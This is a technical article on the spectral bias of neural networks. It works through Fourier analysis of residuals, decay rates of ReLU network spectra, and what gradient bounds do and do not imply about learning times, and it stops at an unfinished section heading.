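# Fourier analysis of how neural networks learn under gradient descent, from spectral bounds to predicted learning times

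## Frequencies of a function and what gradient descent does to them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly measuring the error between its output and the desired values, then adjusting all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The network usually learns the broad shape of the desired function, called the target, well before the fine detail. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, the slow wave appears in the output first, and the ripple can take many times as many steps. This tendency to fit low frequencies before high ones is called spectral bias or the frequency principle.

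Two groups independently reported the effect in the summer of 2018, and each named it. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sums of sine waves and called it "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, first circulated in June 2018. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) called it the "frequency principle", or F-Principle, in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, which they submitted on 3 July with a footnote mentioning a similar result from almost the same time. They saw networks learn low frequencies before high ones on handwritten digits, small photographs and curves, using tens to thousands of units per layer and one to tens of hidden layers. When they trained a network on a rounded version of sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), it fitted the slowest wave first, even though the fastest wave is the tallest.

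The tendency to learn low frequencies first has exceptions. Xu, Zhang and Xiao limited their claim to targets with mostly low-frequency content, and found it hard to see a clear order when training started from large random parameters. In *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis*, Xu (2018) built a target whose strongest component had the highest frequency. Errors at the other frequencies oscillated during training instead of settling one after another, though the low-frequency errors recovered faster. Iterative methods in general don't always work from low to high frequency either. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, with a network and with the Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency error first. The order therefore depends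 on what the procedure adjusts and how, and any explanation has to start from a precise account of frequency.

### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier transform describes a function by the waves that add up to it. For a function $f$ of one variable it is

$$\tilde f(k)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(x)\,e^{-ikx}\,dx,\qquad e^{-ikx}=\cos kx-i\sin kx .$$

The wave $e^{ikx}$ has frequency $k$, meaning it completes $k$ full turns as $x$ increases by $2\pi$. The size of the complex number $\tilde f(k)$ measures how much of that wave $f$ contains, and its angle sets where the wave starts. Papers put factors of $2\pi$ in different places, which rescales the numbers but doesn't affect the arguments.

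In an experiment one has the function only at a finite number of points. With $n$ evenly spaced points $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$, the discrete Fourier coefficients are

$$\hat f_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} f(x_j)\,e^{-2\pi i jk/n}.$$

Xu, Zhang and colleagues sampled $f(x)=\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$ at 201 points between −3.14 and 3.14, almost exactly one period. Since $\sin mx=(e^{imx}-e^{-imx})/2i$, each sine contributes two coefficients of size 1/2, one at $k=m$ and one at $k=-m$. The six coefficients at $k=\pm1,\pm3,\pm5$ therefore describe the whole curve, and the rest are zero or very close to it. The highest frequency that 201 points can distinguish is 100, because any faster wave has the same values at the sample points as some slower one.

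The full set of coefficients is the function's spectrum. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that a smooth function has small coefficients at high frequencies, because a function that changes little when its input changes little is mostly a sum of slowly oscillating waves. The wave $\sin kx$ has slopes as steep as $k$, so a function with gentle slopes can have only a small coefficient for it when $k$ is large. The spectral decay is how fast the coefficients shrink as $k$ grows.

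"Spectral" has a second meaning in the same literature. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and has nothing to do with waves. Rahaman and colleagues use both senses in one paper because their limit on the size of the Fourier coefficients depends on the spectral norms of the weights. A network can learn higher frequencies with little change in its spectral norms, as Xu found with a wide network that fitted one frequency after another from low to high.

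For images, "frequency" is ambiguous too. Image frequency belongs to a single picture and measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. An evenly grey picture has only frequency zero, and a sharp edge adds high frequencies. Response frequency belongs to the function that turns pictures into outputs. Xu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that takes the 784 pixel values of a handwritten 0 or 1 and returns the label. Its Fourier transform has 784 frequency coordinates, and the $i$-th measures how rapidly the output varies with the brightness of pixel $i$. If the classifier has strong high response frequencies, a tiny change to the picture can change the label. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, and the function to be learned may vary slowly even when the pictures are full of sharp edges. Belis and colleagues note that the filters in image-processing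 networks act on the frequencies of the image, not on those of the model function.

### The residual and the loss

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, and $y(x)$ for the target. The residual is the difference,

$$r(x)=f_\theta(x)-y(x),\qquad \hat r_k=\hat f_k-\hat y_k ,$$

and its Fourier coefficients show what the network has still to learn. Suppose the target is the three-sine function and the network starts with an output of zero. Then $r=-y$, and the residual has coefficients of size 1/2 at all six frequencies. Once the network has fitted the first two waves exactly, $r=-\sin 5x$ and only the pair at $k=\pm5$ remains. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran this case with one hidden layer of 8,000 units. The error at $k=1$ vanished very fast, the error at $k=3$ much more slowly, and the error at $k=5$ last. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators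 I* (2026), the high-frequency part of the residual often remains noticeable even after the loss has practically stopped falling.

Plots of this kind usually show the relative error $|\hat r_k|/|\hat y_k|$. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained networks to map the input of a discretised Poisson equation to its solution. In their dense networks (each unit connected to every unit of the next layer), the error left after training was nearly the same size at every frequency. The true solution has smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, so the relative error rose with frequency even though the network had not learned any frequency more slowly than another. A rising relative error is therefore weak evidence about learning speed unless the absolute error is shown with it.

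Training usually minimises the squared loss, the average of the squared residual over the data. Parseval's theorem turns that average into a sum over frequencies:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}|r(x_j)|^2=\sum_k|\hat r_k|^2 .$$

This follows from writing $r$ as a sum of waves and multiplying out the square. The product of two different waves is itself a wave that completes a whole number of turns over the samples, so it averages to zero, and only the squared terms contribute to the loss. In the example, the starting loss is the average of $(\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x)^2$, which is 3/2. The six nonzero Fourier coefficients each have squared magnitude 1/4, which also adds up to 3/2. Fitting the first wave removes 1/2 from the loss.

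An error of a given size adds the same amount to this sum at every frequency, whether $k=1$ or $k=50$, so the squared loss alone doesn't explain why the network learns low frequencies first. The explanation must lie in how the parameters control the output.

The identity holds only under certain conditions. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, state it for a bounded interval $[a,b]$ with frequencies spaced $2\pi/(b-a)$ apart; waves at other spacings overlap and leave cross terms. Data concentrated in one part of the interval also leave cross terms, because the average then gives that part more weight. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, does not split this way, although Xu and colleagues still saw networks learn low frequencies before high ones when they trained with it.

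### The chain rule for one coefficient

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the parameters move continuously according to $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$. The target stays fixed during training, so the residual changes only through the network's output, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\hat r_k}{dt}=\frac{d\hat f_k}{dt}=\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

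The first factor is the gradient of the coefficient, which lists how strongly $\hat f_k$ responds to each parameter. The second is the parameter velocity, which lists how fast each parameter changes. Theories of spectral bias are essentially estimates of these two factors or their product.

The velocity is one vector, the same for all frequencies. If two coefficients change at different speeds at some moment, the whole difference comes from the first factor: from its length, or from the angle it makes with the velocity. The length sets a ceiling,

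$$\left|\frac{d\hat r_k}{dt}\right|\le\left\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\right\|\,\left\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\| ,$$

and the speed reaches this ceiling only if the two vectors line up. At a right angle the coefficient does not move, however long they are.

The velocity itself depends on what remains to be learned, since it is the downhill direction of a loss that sums over all frequencies. Substituting that sum into the chain rule gives, for a real-valued network and evenly spaced samples,

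$$\frac{d\hat r_k}{dt}=-2\sum_l K_{kl}\,\hat r_l,\qquad K_{kl}=\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\cdot\overline{\nabla_\theta\hat f_l},$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. The numbers $K_{kl}$ are the tangent kernel, the function that determines how a training step on one example changes the output elsewhere, written here in terms of frequencies. The term with $l=k$ has the coefficient $K_{kk}=\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\|^2$ and damps the error at frequency $k$. The other terms let an error at one frequency push on the coefficient at another, and they can speed up or hold back the learning of $k$.

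Wang and Gu derive the same split exactly, for finite steps, in models that add up fixed functions with trainable weights. If the fixed functions are the Fourier waves themselves, scaled to unit length, all mixing terms vanish, and each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error at every included frequency by $1-\eta$. This special case has no spectral bias, so gradient descent alone does not cause the bias in these models. Waves that the model leaves out have $K_{kk}=0$, and their error never changes. For general fixed functions, Wang and Gu factor $K_{kk}$ into a capacity, which is the share of wave $k$ that the model can represent, and the average speed at which it learns that share. A small $K_{kk}$ can therefore mean that the model cannot represent much of the wave, that it learns the wave slowly, or both.

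When frequencies mix, they no longer have individual learning rates. Ainslie and colleagues find that each frequency has its own rate only when the directions that the kernel only rescales coincide with the waves. In their dense networks, these directions spread over many frequencies.

Xu's 2018 calculation starts from the loss at one frequency, $L(k)=\tfrac12|\hat r_k|^2$, and differentiates it with respect to a single parameter. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, a smooth S-shaped activation, the result is the remaining error $|\hat r_k|$ times a factor that falls rapidly with $k$ when the weights are small. A large enough error at a high frequency can outweigh this small factor, which helps explain the exceptions where a high frequency dominates the parameter updates before the network has finished learning a low one.

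### Upper limits on speed and forecasts of speed

Many estimates of these factors come in big-O notation. Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, defines $O(f(n))$ as standing for any function whose magnitude stays below a constant times $f(n)$ for all large $n$. The statement

$$\left|\frac{d\hat r_k}{dt}\right|=O(1/k)$$

therefore means that some constant $C$ exists for which the speed is at most $C/k$ once $k$ is large enough. Despite the equals sign it is an inequality. The notation leaves out the value of $C$, and it also leaves out how large $k$ has to be.

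Such a limit can be very loose. The University of Toronto course notes *Big-O, Omega, and Theta* point out that $n+10$ is $O(n^{100})$, which is correct but almost useless. Similarly, speeds of $C/k$, $C/k^2$ and zero all satisfy the $O(1/k)$ limit. In 1976 Knuth complained about people who rejected a sorting method "because its running time is $O(n^2)$", although an upper limit on the running time is no reason to expect a long one.

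A higher frequency can change faster than a lower one even if the upper limit on its speed is smaller. If $C=1$, the limit is 1 at $k=1$ and 0.2 at $k=5$. Actual speeds of 0.01 at $k=1$ and 0.1 at $k=5$ are within both limits, but the higher frequency changes ten times as fast.

The upper limit on speed gives a minimum learning time. If the speed at frequency $k$ never exceeds $C/k$, then removing an error of size $A$ there takes at least $Ak/C$. For the three-sine target, with $A=1/2$, that is $0.5/C$ at $k=1$ and $2.5/C$ at $k=5$, but the true times could both be $100/C$. Wang and Gu make a related distinction about earlier work on the frequency principle, separating results on gradients, or on changes during training, from the time that one Fourier error needs to fall below a given threshold. Predicting that time requires an equation for the speed, or at least a lower limit as well as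 an upper one.

Upper bounds on learning speed are still sometimes read as predictions. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) restates the upper bound of Rahaman and colleagues on how fast the coefficient at frequency $k$ changes, $O(k^{-\Delta})$ with $\Delta\ge1$, but puts a proportionality sign in front of the $O$. It then concludes that the network's output collapses to its low-frequency part within any finite training budget. The bound supports a weaker conclusion. If one constant $C$ holds throughout a training run of length $T$, the coefficient at frequency $k$ can move by at most $CT/k^{\Delta}$, so an error of fixed size must survive at all sufficiently high frequencies. Those frequencies could begin at $k=10$ or at $k=10{,}000$, depending on $C$.

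## How fast the Fourier spectrum of a ReLU network decays

The waves a network can learn are limited by how large the Fourier coefficients of its output can be. For ReLU networks, these coefficients have an explicit formula. Each hidden unit computes max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a bias. Adding and composing such functions always gives a continuous function made of linear pieces, and Rahaman and colleagues worked out the spectrum from that shape. They also cite a 2018 theorem by Arora and colleagues that proves the converse, that every continuous piecewise-linear function is the output of some ReLU network. The decay rates below are therefore properties of piecewise-linear functions in general, and the architecture affects only the constants in front of them.

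### One input

Take a network with one input and suppose that its output is zero outside a bounded interval, a property called compact support. (Most trained networks do not vanish far from the data, and their transforms need more care.) Because $f$ is zero at both ends, integrating by parts once gives

$$\tilde f(k)=\frac{1}{ik}\int f'(x)\,e^{-ikx}\,dx .$$

The slope $f'$ is constant on each piece, so each piece integrates exactly and leaves one term at each of its two ends. Every kink $x_j$ ends one piece and starts the next, so it collects the slope on its right minus the slope on its left. Call that change of slope $c_j$. Then

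$$\tilde f(k)=-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j c_j\,e^{-ikx_j},\qquad |\tilde f(k)|\le\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j|c_j| .$$

The simplest example is the hat function, $h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. It rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Its slope changes by $+1$, $-2$ and $+1$ at the three kinks, so

$$\tilde h(k)=-\frac{e^{ik}-2+e^{-ik}}{k^2}=\frac{2-2\cos k}{k^2}.$$

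At $k=\pi$ this is $4/\pi^2\approx0.405$, and at $k=3\pi$ it is about 0.045, nine times smaller at three times the frequency. The absolute slope changes add up to 4, so the upper bound is $4/k^2$. The hat's transform equals this bound at every odd multiple of $\pi$ and is zero at $2\pi$, $4\pi$ and so on.

The $1/k^2$ bound gives the correct decay rate, even though the coefficients repeatedly fall below it. Averaged over a long range of $k$, the squared magnitude of the kink sum tends to $\sum_j c_j^2$, which is 6 for the hat. The spectrum of a piecewise-linear function with at least one kink therefore cannot decay faster than $1/k^2$ overall.

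By this inequality, a function with a coefficient of size $A$ at frequency $k$ must have a total slope change of at least $Ak^2$. For the same $A$, ten times the frequency therefore raises this minimum a hundredfold. For example, a fine piecewise-linear approximation of $\sin mx$ on an interval of length $2\pi$ has a coefficient of about $\pi$ at $k=m$, so its total slope change must be at least about $\pi m^2$. The actual total is about $4m^2$, roughly 27% above the minimum.

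The argument requires finite slopes as well as a finite number of pieces. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of $\sqrt{|x|}$, which is continuous everywhere and smooth except at zero, where its slope is infinite. Its Fourier transform decays only as $k^{-1.5}$.

### Many inputs

With $d$ inputs, the pieces become regions of $d$-dimensional space. For any input, each hidden unit is either on ($u$ positive) or off. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a convex polytope $P_\epsilon$, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Inside it the network is linear, $f(\mathbf x)=W_\epsilon\mathbf x+b_\epsilon$, and its gradient $W_\epsilon$ is the product of the weight matrices with the entries of switched-off units set to zero.

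The frequency is now a vector $\mathbf k$ with length $k$, and its direction is the direction in which the wave oscillates. The divergence theorem takes the place of integration by parts. If $f$ has compact support, the divergence of $\mathbf k f(\mathbf x)e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ integrates to zero over all space. Write $\tilde 1_P$ for the transform of the function that equals 1 inside a polytope $P$ and 0 outside it. Working out the divergence and solving for $\tilde f$ then gives Lemma 1 of Rahaman and colleagues:

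$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=-\frac{i}{k^2}\sum_\epsilon(\mathbf k\cdot W_\epsilon)\,\tilde 1_{P_\epsilon}(\mathbf k) .$$

They print it with $+i$. The version in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) has $-i$, and the hat function confirms the minus sign. The sign doesn't affect the size of the coefficients.

In Lemma 1 the factor $\mathbf k\cdot W_\epsilon$ grows like $k$, so together with $1/k^2$ it supplies one factor of $1/k$. The rest of the decay has to come from $\tilde 1_P$. Diaz, Le and Robins (2016), in *Fourier transforms of polytopes, solid angle sums, and discrete volume*, compute it by working down through the polytope's faces. Let $F$ be a face of any dimension, $G$ one of the faces that bound it, $\mathbf N_F(G)$ the unit vector pointing out of $F$ across $G$, and $\mathbf p$ the part of $\mathbf k$ that lies along $F$.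 In the convention used here,

$$\tilde F(\mathbf k)=i\sum_{G}\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf N_F(G)}{\|\mathbf p\|^2}\,\tilde G(\mathbf k)\quad\text{if }\mathbf p\neq0 .$$

Each step of the recursion replaces a face by its boundary and gains a factor of about $1/k$. If $\mathbf p=0$, the wave is constant along $F$, so the integral is the volume of $F$ times a phase, and the recursion stops with no further decay. For most directions of $\mathbf k$, the wave varies along every edge, so the recursion continues down to the corners and gives $d$ factors of $1/k$. If $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to an edge or a larger face, the recursion stops there and gives fewer factors.

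A square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ shows both cases. Its transform is $(2\sin k_1/k_1)(2\sin k_2/k_2)$. In a slanted direction both fractions shrink, so the product falls as $1/k^2$. Along the horizontal axis $k_2=0$, the second fraction stays at 2, so the transform falls only as $1/k$.

Lemma 2 of Rahaman and colleagues collects these terms by the number of steps taken, and combining it with Lemma 1 gives their Theorem 1. Written out for any frequency other than zero, it is

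$$\tilde f_\theta(\mathbf k)=1_{H_1}(\mathbf k)\,\frac{C_1(\theta,\mathbf k)}{k^{2}}+\dots+1_{H_d}(\mathbf k)\,\frac{C_d(\theta,\mathbf k)}{k^{d+1}} .$$

Here $H_n$ is the set of frequency vectors perpendicular to some face of dimension $d-n$. It is a union of finitely many $n$-dimensional subspaces (lines for $n=1$, planes for $n=2$, and the whole space for $n=d$). The indicator $1_{H_n}$ makes its term zero at frequencies outside $H_n$.

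Theorem 1 describes the coefficients $C_n$ as $\Theta(1)$, meaning that they stay between two positive constants at large $k$. The appendix proves only the upper bound, and the zeros of the hat function rule out the lower one. The lecture notes correct this to state only that the coefficients stay bounded. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on each coefficient of the output, like the kink sum in one dimension.

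### Why direction matters so much

A randomly chosen direction is perpendicular to no face except the corners, so only the $n=d$ term contributes and the spectrum decays as $k^{-d-1}$. In a direction perpendicular to a boundary between two regions, the $n=1$ term is present and the decay can be as slow as $k^{-2}$. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, these rates are $k^{-785}$ and $k^{-2}$.

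A function of two inputs makes the contrast easier to see. Let $p(\mathbf x)=\max(0,\,1-\max(|x_1|,|x_2|))$, a pyramid of height 1 on the same square base. Three hidden layers are enough to compute it. Its transform is

$$\tilde p(\mathbf k)=\frac{4}{k^2}\left[\frac{\sin(k_1+k_2)}{k_1+k_2}+\frac{\sin(k_1-k_2)}{k_1-k_2}-\cos k_1\frac{\sin k_2}{k_2}-\cos k_2\frac{\sin k_1}{k_1}\right].$$

In a generic direction all four terms in the bracket fall as $1/k$, so the coefficient decays as $k^{-3}$. Along the axes or the diagonals, one of the fractions has a zero denominator and takes the value 1, so the bracket no longer shrinks and the coefficient decays only as $k^{-2}$. At $k=50$, the coefficient has size 0.0016 at frequency vector $(50,0)$ and about the same on the diagonal. At $(40,30)$, which has the same length, it is 0.0001.

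Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, give the many-dimensional counterpart of the kink sum. They take the Laplacian of a compactly supported piecewise-linear function, the sum of its second derivatives. It is zero inside every region and concentrated on the boundaries, with a weight equal to the jump in the gradient there. In the notation used here,

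$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=-\frac1{k^2}\sum_j c_j\int_{B_j}e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,ds ,$$

where $B_j$ is a boundary and $|c_j|$ the size of the gradient jump across it. Suppose that $\mathbf k$ points at right angles to $B_1$ and that no other boundary is parallel to $B_1$. The wave is then constant along $B_1$, whose integral is its full area times a phase, while all the other integrals die away. Ongie and colleagues prove that the sum then tends to a nonzero constant in size, so the $k^{-2}$ rate in Theorem 1 is attained. They add that any compactly supported piecewise-linear function without such a boundary can be given one by an arbitrarily small change, so the slow directions are the normal case.

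This form also yields the bound $|\tilde f(\mathbf k)|\le k^{-2}\sum_j|c_j|\,\mathrm{area}(B_j)$, which holds in every direction and at every $k$. For the pyramid the sum is 16. Theorem 1 applies to each direction separately, and its constants grow without limit as the direction approaches a boundary's normal, because the recursion divides by the length of $\mathbf p$. One degree away from the horizontal axis, the pyramid's vertical edges still contribute more than four fifths of their full strength up to $k\approx57$, and the faster decay begins to show only beyond that.

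The transform also decays slowly in directions near these slow ones, up to high frequencies, so the decay rate in almost every direction is a poor guide to the average. Brandolini, Hofmann and Iosevich (2003), in *Sharp rate of average decay of the Fourier transform*, prove that for any bounded convex set, the root-mean-square of the transform over all directions at frequency $R$ falls as $R^{-(d+1)/2}$ and no faster. For the square this is $R^{-1.5}$, although the rate in almost every direction is $R^{-2}$. The peaks around the edge normals narrow as $R$ grows, but too slowly for their contribution to the average to become negligible. The regions of a ReLU network are convex, so combining this result with Lemma 1 gives an average bound of $R^{-(d+3)/2}$ for the network's output. With ten inputs, this is $R^{-6.5}$, compared with $R^{-11}$ in a generic direction.

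Some later papers omit this distinction. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* gives the whole sum in Theorem 1 as $O(k^{-d-1})$, which accounts for only the smallest term. The rate that holds in every direction is $O(k^{-2})$. The lecture notes warn against reading the theorem as a single decay law with a fixed exponent.

### Networks with one hidden layer

The spectrum of a shallow network has a much simpler layout. A single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x-b)$ varies only along $\mathbf w$, so its transform is zero except on the line through the origin in that direction. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) shows that the transform of a one-hidden-layer network is a sum of such lines, one per unit, with weights that depend on the activation function. With two or more inputs, these lines cover almost none of frequency space. Ongie and colleagues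 note that such a network also can't be zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere. The pyramid therefore needs at least two hidden layers.

Letting the width grow without limit fills in the gaps between the lines, but the sum of squared weights may also have to grow without limit. Ongie and colleagues measure a function by the smallest such sum that a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width needs to approximate it. For an integrable function, this sum is finite only if the transform falls at least as fast as $k^{-(d+1)}$ along every ray. The transform of a generic piecewise-linear function with compact support falls only as $k^{-2}$ in some directions, so the sum is infinite whenever $d\ge2$. A network with two hidden layers and small weights can represent some of these functions exactly.

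Fourier arguments about what networks can represent are older than the work on spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues cite Barron (1993), who used Fourier properties of a function to bound the error of approximating it with a network, and Eldan and Shamir (2016), who used the restricted support of two-layer spectra to prove that some functions are easy to represent with a deeper network but not with a two-layer one. Both results concern the best network that exists and don't involve gradient descent.

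*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) derives the explicit transform of another special case, fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the transform scales exactly as $k^{-d-1}$ along any direction in which it is an ordinary function, without the oscillations in the hat's transform.

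### The constant in front

The exponents are the same for every ReLU network, so differences between architectures can only appear in the numerator of Theorem 1. Rahaman and colleagues bound it by a constant times $N_fL_f$. $N_f$ counts the linear regions. $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope found in any of them, which is the largest of the lengths $\|W_\epsilon\|$. The slope has a bound in terms of the weights:

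$$L_f\le\prod_{l=1}^{L+1}\|W^{(l)}\|\le\|\theta\|_\infty^{L+1}\,\sqrt d\,\prod_{l=1}^{L}d_l ,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_l$ the width of layer $l$ and $\|\theta\|_\infty$ the size of the largest parameter. The first step holds because a chain of functions can stretch a distance by at most the product of what each can do, and a ReLU never stretches anything. For the second, a matrix with $I$ rows and $J$ columns and no entry larger than $m$ has spectral norm at most $m\sqrt{IJ}$. Every hidden width appears in two neighbouring matrices, so the square roots pair up.

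For a network with one input, six hidden layers of 256 units and no weight larger than 0.1, the bound on the slope is $0.1^7\times256^6$, or about 28 million. Doubling the limit on the weights multiplies the bound by 128, doubling the width multiplies it by 64, and adding a seventh hidden layer of the same width multiplies it by about 26. In general, the bound grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. The number of regions can grow in the same way, according to results the paper cites from Montufar and colleagues and from Raghu and colleagues.

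These numbers are far higher than real networks reach. A network would reach them only if every weight were at its limit and every layer stretched the same signal as much as it could. The product $N_fL_f$ also counts every region as if it had the steepest slope of any region. According to the formula of Ongie and colleagues, the size of the gradient jumps and the area over which they occur matter instead, so a boundary between two regions with the same gradient adds nothing.

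Rahaman and colleagues use the numerator to explain why networks learn high frequencies late in training. The weights can only grow gradually, so the upper bound on high-frequency coefficients also rises gradually. The spectral norms of their six-layer network did rise as it fitted higher frequencies. But a higher bound doesn't make the coefficients grow, and a bound in the tens of millions is unlikely to be what limits them. Xu's wide network learned successive frequencies with little change in its spectral norms, which also suggests that the bound isn't what delays high frequencies.

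### High frequencies in parameter space

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily a trained network loses its high frequencies. They trained a network to fit a sum of equal-amplitude waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved all its parameters a small distance in each of 100 random directions and averaged the resulting spectra. The higher frequencies shrank much more than the lower ones. They interpret this to mean that the parameter settings that express high frequencies take up little of the parameter space.

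An appendix attempts to prove this from Theorem 1. It considers all networks of a given shape whose weights do not exceed a limit. The share of them with a coefficient larger than $\epsilon$ at some frequency above $k$ is stated to be $O(k^{-\Delta-1})$, where $\Delta$ lies between 1 and $d$ depending on the direction of $\mathbf k$. The lecture notes reproduce the proof.

If all the networks vanish outside the same bounded region, the proof shows that the share is exactly zero past a cutoff frequency, but it gives no bound below that cutoff. Each network's coefficients stay below $M/k^2$ for some $M$, and so below $\epsilon$ once $k>\sqrt{M/\epsilon}$. One value of $M$ covers all the networks because the limit on the weights caps the slopes and the architecture caps the number of boundaries. The $O(k^{-\Delta-1})$ statement is true, as it is for any quantity that eventually becomes zero,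 but it doesn't describe how the share shrinks over the frequencies a network fits, so the perturbation experiment remains the better evidence.

### Fitting a spike

Rahaman and colleagues tested how depth, width and weight size affect the spectrum by training networks to reproduce a single spike at $x=0.5$. A spike contains every frequency equally, and here the target's coefficients were all 0.005, so any fall-off in the network's spectrum comes from the network and its training. Every run used 60,000 full-batch steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.0003.

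One set of runs varied depth with 16 units per layer, a second varied width with depth 3, and a third varied the cap on the size of the weights with depth 6 and width 64. The first two sets capped the weights at 10. Adding layers greatly improved the fit at high frequencies. Widening them helped much less, even though width grew by repeated multiplication and depth only by addition. Loosening the cap also let the network reach higher frequencies.

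All three trends match the direction of the bound. Rahaman and colleagues take the weight-cap result as evidence that the dependence on $L_f$ can be tight, but the experiment doesn't support that much. If the dependence were tight, coefficients would grow in proportion to $L_f$ when the number of regions and the frequency stay fixed. The experiment shows spectra as colour maps for a few settings of the cap, with no measured slopes, region counts or fitted exponents. Changing the cap also changes the training path.

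A rough calculation suggests that the weight bound did not keep the networks with a cap of 10 from fitting high frequencies. If the spike is one sample of height 1 among 200, which would give the flat level of 0.005, a hat function of slope 200 reproduces it. With three hidden layers of 16 units and weights up to 10, the bound allows a slope of about 41 million. Where a network of that size still missed high frequencies after 60,000 steps, gradient descent had probably not yet found parameters that fit them. A limit on the number of kinks could also play a part, but a hat needs only three. The experiment has a single input, so it cannot test the part of Theorem 1 that concerns direction.

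## The bound on each gradient update and what it says about time

The decay of the output's spectrum limits how large a Fourier coefficient can be. Bounding how fast the coefficient changes also requires its gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta\hat f_k$, which enters through the chain rule. Rahaman and colleagues obtain this gradient by differentiating their formula for the spectrum. It decays one power of $k$ more slowly than the spectrum, because training can move the output's kinks as well as sharpen them.

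### Moving a kink

With one input and compact support, the coefficient is $-k^{-2}\sum_j c_j e^{-ikx_j}$, where $c_j$ is the change of slope at the kink $x_j$. A parameter that alters only the slope changes leaves the factor $1/k^2$ in place. A parameter that moves a kink brings down a factor of $k$ from the exponent:

$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial x_j}=\frac{i\,c_j}{k}\,e^{-ikx_j},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial x_j}\right|=\frac{|c_j|}{k}.$$

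In the hat function, suppose the peak slides from 0 to a nearby point $a$ while its height stays at 1 and its feet stay at $\pm1$. All three slope changes then vary a little too, and the full derivative at $a=0$ is

$$\frac{\partial\tilde h}{\partial a}=-\frac{2i}{k}\left(1-\frac{\sin k}{k}\right).$$

As the peak moves right, the hat's left side falls and its right side rises, so the hat's rate of change with respect to the peak's position jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at $x=0$. Functions with jumps have Fourier coefficients that fall as $1/k$. Between $k=\pi$ and $k=3\pi$, the coefficient of this rate of change falls threefold in size, from 0.637 to 0.212, while the coefficient of the hat falls ninefold.

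Making the hat taller instead changes the output by a multiple of the hat, so the response still decays as $1/k^2$. In a network, the output weights act this way because they rescale hidden units without moving their kinks. The slower $1/k$ decay comes from the biases and the earlier weights.

Proposition 1 of Rahaman and colleagues extends this result to any number of inputs and layers. Along a fixed direction, $k$ appears in their formula only in the powers $k^{-n-1}$ and in phases that depend on the positions of the corners of the linear regions. Those positions depend on the parameters, so differentiating a phase multiplies its term by a factor of $k$. So if $\tilde f=O(k^{-\Delta-1})$ in some direction, then $\partial\tilde f/\partial\theta=O(k^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ lies between 1 and the number of inputs $d$.

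The paper also writes this as $O(k\tilde f)$, which holds for decay rates but can fail at individual frequencies. For example, at $k=2\pi$ the hat's Fourier coefficient is exactly zero, but that coefficient's derivative with respect to the peak's position has magnitude $1/\pi\approx0.318$.

### From the gradient to the speed

Equation 9 of the paper multiplies this response by the parameter velocity. For the residual $r$ it reads, with an inequality where the paper prints an equals sign,

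$$\left|\frac{d\tilde r}{dt}\right|=\left|\frac{d\tilde f}{dt}\right|\le\underbrace{\left\|\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial\theta}\right\|}_{O(k^{-\Delta})}\left\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\|=O(k^{-\Delta}).$$

With more than one parameter the two sides generally differ, but the upper limit survives the correction.

The last step treats the velocity as independent of $k$. Rahaman and colleagues note that any sum over frequencies in the loss gradient runs over a different variable. This independence holds within one run, because the same velocity acts on every coefficient at any moment. The velocity still depends on the target, the current weights and the time, so Equation 9 can be used to compare the limits at two frequencies at one moment, but not to compare two networks trained on different targets or one network early and late in training.

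The exponent $\Delta$ also depends on the current weights. For a network on 784-pixel images, $\Delta=784$ in almost every direction. If the bound kept this exponent and the same constant throughout training, doubling the frequency would multiply the minimum learning time by $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. Training can avoid this by turning a region boundary to face the direction of the wave, which lowers $\Delta$ to 1. The bound is $O(1/k)$ in every direction, whatever the weights.

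### A target with one frequency

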